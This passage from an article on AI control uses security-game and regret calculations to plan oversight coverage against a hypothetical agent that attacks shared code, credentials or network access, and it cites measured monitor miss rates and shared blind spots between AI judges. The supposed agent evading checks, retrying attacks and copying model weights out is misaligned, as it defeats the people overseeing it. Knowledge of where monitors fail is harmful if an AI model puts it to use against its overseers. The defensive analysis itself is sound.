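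The important addition is that detection depends on the method. Suppose the company spends 0.5 of its coverage on running the monitor at all five targets and keeps 1.0 for human review. The result depends on how the monitor's mistakes relate to the agent's choices and to the reviewers' own mistakes:

| What the monitor catches | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|
| A random half of harmful actions, independently of the reviewers | 28.09 |
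| Half of harmful actions, all of which reviewers would also catch | 31.11 |
| None of the actions this agent would choose | 56.17 |

In the first two cases, the combination is much better than review alone. In the third, the company has paid for a monitor that does nothing against this attacker and has less review than before. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the reviewers', it is worth its price only if it stops at least about 18% of the attacks the agent would actually choose. Its average detection rate on a test set doesn't show whether it meets that threshold, since the test set may contain different actions from the ones the agent would choose.

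### If the checks are weaker than expected

The rest of the example leaves out the sandbox and the separate monitor and returns to the original plan. Suppose the company believes the detection rate is 0.8, but it is really 0.4. The expected loss at the shared code is then 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6755) = 72.98. A company that knew the true rate would give 0.94 to the shared code, 0.56 to the training jobs and nothing to the credentials. Its expected loss would be 62.22, so the regret is 10.76. With weaker checks, the company can no longer push the expected loss at the two most valuable targets below 60, so the credentials are no longer the agent's best choice.

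An error this large is realistic. Anthropic reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. During later adversarial testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, Anthropic strengthened the check and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

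*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product in April on tasks that were deliberately unclear about how far the agent was allowed to go. The check missed 81% of the dangerous actions. The paper attributes the gap to a different workload and does not regard its result as contradicting the company's 17%. A company could report its test results honestly and still be wrong by a factor of two or more about the miss rate on its agents' work next month.

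The study also separates coverage from detection. Of 253 actions that changed something, the check evaluated 160, or 63%. The others were file edits inside the project, which it skips by design. It caught about 30% of the dangerous actions it did evaluate. Multiplying 63% by 30% gives 19%, which matches the share caught overall. Improving the classifier alone would not help with the file edits that the check skips.

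Planning for weak checks can also increase losses. If the company plans for a rate of 0.4 and the true rate is 0.8, it needlessly leaves the credentials unprotected and loses 60 instead of 45.96.

| Plan | Coverage of the first three targets | Loss if detection is 0.8 | Loss if detection is 0.4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 0.8 | 0.68, 0.53, 0.29 | 45.96 | 72.98 | 10.76 |
| Assume 0.4 | 0.94, 0.56, 0 | 60.00 | 62.22 | 14.04 |
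| Minimax regret | 0.84, 0.46, 0.20 | 50.33 | 66.60 | 4.38 |

The pessimistic plan has the lowest worst-case loss but the highest regret. At any detection rate between 0.4 and 0.8, the minimax-regret plan is at most 4.38 units worse than the best plan for that rate. It is probably the most sensible of the three for a company that can't tell where in that range its reviewers' detection rate falls.

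### If a target is worth more than expected

The company estimated the loss from an attack on network access at 40 and gave that target no coverage. Suppose the true loss is 90, perhaps because an open connection would let the agent copy model weights to an outside machine. The agent then always attacks network access, and the company loses 90. The best plan would cover the first four targets at 0.55, 0.38, 0.09 and 0.48, for a loss of 55.69. The difference, 34.31, is the company's regret, which is more than three times the regret from halving the detection rate.

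The opposite mistake adds much less loss. If the company plans for 90 and the true loss is 40, it loses 55.69 instead of 45.96, a regret of 9.73. If these are the only two possibilities, planning for 90 gives the lower average loss when the company thinks 90 has more than a 22% chance of being right.

If the loss could be anything from 40 to 90, the company can also look for the plan that minimizes the maximum regret, *R*. The first three targets may then each have an expected loss of up to 45.96 + *R*, since 45.96 is the best possible result if network access is worth 40. Network access may have an expected loss of up to 55.69 + *R* if it is worth 90. Raising *R* reduces the coverage needed to meet these limits, which falls to the available 1.5 when *R* is about 7.6.

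| Plan | Coverage of the first four targets | Loss if network access is worth 40 | Loss if it is worth 90 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 40 | 0.68, 0.53, 0.29, 0 | 45.96 | 90.00 | 34.31 |
| Assume 90 | 0.55, 0.38, 0.09, 0.48 | 55.69 | 55.69 | 9.73 |
| Minimax regret | 0.58, 0.41, 0.13, 0.37 | 53.54 | 63.27 | 7.58 |

Most of the benefit comes from giving network access substantial coverage. Moving from the first plan to the second cuts the largest regret by almost 25 units, and moving to the minimax-regret plan cuts it by only 2 more.

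The advantage over a worst-case plan can be larger in other games. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard and three targets, in which the defender knows its own payoffs but only a range for the attacker's. If the first target is attacked, the defender's payoff is −7 without a guard and −6 with one. The worst-case plan always guards this target because it has the worst outcomes, although the guard barely improves them. If the attacker prefers the second target, the defender gets −6 instead of the 5 it could have had with a guard there, so the regret is 11. The minimax-regret plan divides the guard's time 34%, 44% and 22% among the three targets, and its largest regret is 6.2.

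Nguyen and colleagues also use regret to decide which payoffs to ask an expert about, because narrowing a range is a waste if it would not change the plan. The same idea works here. If the true loss at one target is 20% above the estimate, the original plan has the following regret:

| Target with the higher loss | Estimated loss | True loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | 100 | 120 | 7.15 |
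| Training jobs | 80 | 96 | 6.61 |
| Credentials | 60 | 72 | 5.68 |
| Network access | 40 | 48 | 1.33 |
| Evaluation records | 20 | 24 | 0 |

The evaluation records could be worth twice the estimate without changing the plan. If every estimate could be off by the same percentage, the company should study the shared code first. But some estimates are usually more uncertain than others. A company that is fairly sure of the value of its shared code but can't tell whether network access is worth 40 or 90 should study network access first, even though the best estimate ranks it fourth.

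The original plan remains optimal if the true loss at network access is below 45.96. Above that, the regret grows to 2.68 at a true loss of 50 and 34.31 at 90.

### If the agent can try again

Every figure so far allows the agent a single attempt. At the shared code, the company stops an attempt with probability 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54. If the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

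1 − 0.54³ = 0.84.

One success is enough for the full loss, so the expected loss at the shared code rises from 46 to 84.

The attempts may not be independent. Suppose chance determines which attempts get a check, but reviewers always reach the same verdict on this kind of action. In one case out of five, they never recognize the harm, and the agent succeeds on its first attempt. In the other four, it succeeds unless all three attempts get a check. The overall chance of success is then about 0.75, still far above 0.46.

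If the company expects three attempts, it should concentrate its coverage on fewer targets, because a lightly covered target is almost as exposed after three attempts as one with no coverage. The best plan gives 0.85 to the shared code, 0.65 to the training jobs and nothing to the credentials. Its worst expected loss is 68.7, compared with 84.2 under the original plan.

A better response is to reduce the number of attempts. If the company shuts the agent out as soon as it catches a harmful action, only the first attempt matters and the expected loss returns to 45.96. In this example, that rule reduces the expected loss more than any reallocation of coverage.

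Anthropic found that its automated check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors are independent, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions has an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block, so shutting it down on the first block would interrupt most long tasks. The product instead lets the agent continue after a block and hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

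Those limits suit an agent that makes honest mistakes, but a determined attacker can try repeatedly. If a check independently stops 89% of attempts, at least one of three attempts will get through 30% of the time, and at least one of twenty will get through 90% of the time. A company could set a lower limit for its most valuable targets, where it can better justify interrupting the work, and keep the existing limit for the rest.

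### If two safeguards share a blind spot

Suppose the company puts two checks on every action in the shared code, and each misses 20% of harmful actions, as in the earlier example of safeguards that drift. Together they stop 96% of harmful actions if their mistakes are independent, for an expected loss of 4, but only 80% if they always miss the same actions, for an expected loss of 20.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured where real checks fall between these extremes. It tested a set of fixed text-matching rules and several AI judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

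So when one of the two judges missed a harmful action, the other missed it about half the time. The *beta factor* is the engineering term for the chance that a common cause disables the other safeguards too. If the company's two checks overlap as much as those judges, they stop 90% of harmful actions and leave an expected loss of 10 at the shared code, two and a half times the loss calculated by multiplying their miss rates.

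*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites similar evidence from software. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined five versions of each by majority vote. Voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

Yang's results support combining different kinds of checks over adding more of the same kind. When the rules were added to three AI judges, they caught another 17 to 28 harmful actions, depending on which three judges were used, while a fourth judge caught another 0 to 13. However, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cases they had not been designed for, and no attacker in the study adapted to them. Yang warns against treating the near-independence as protection from an attacker who does adapt.

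A check's score in isolation was also a poor guide to how much protection it added. An extra package of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that the AI judges had missed.

A monitor's miss rate also depends on how uncertain cases are scored. One judge often referred an action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Which figure the company should use in its plan depends on whether anybody reads the referrals in time, so a backlog in the review queue can raise the miss rate. The monitor may also change without notice. For one of Yang's judges, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested. A company that measures how often its safeguards fail together should record which versions it tested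 and repeat the measurement when they change.
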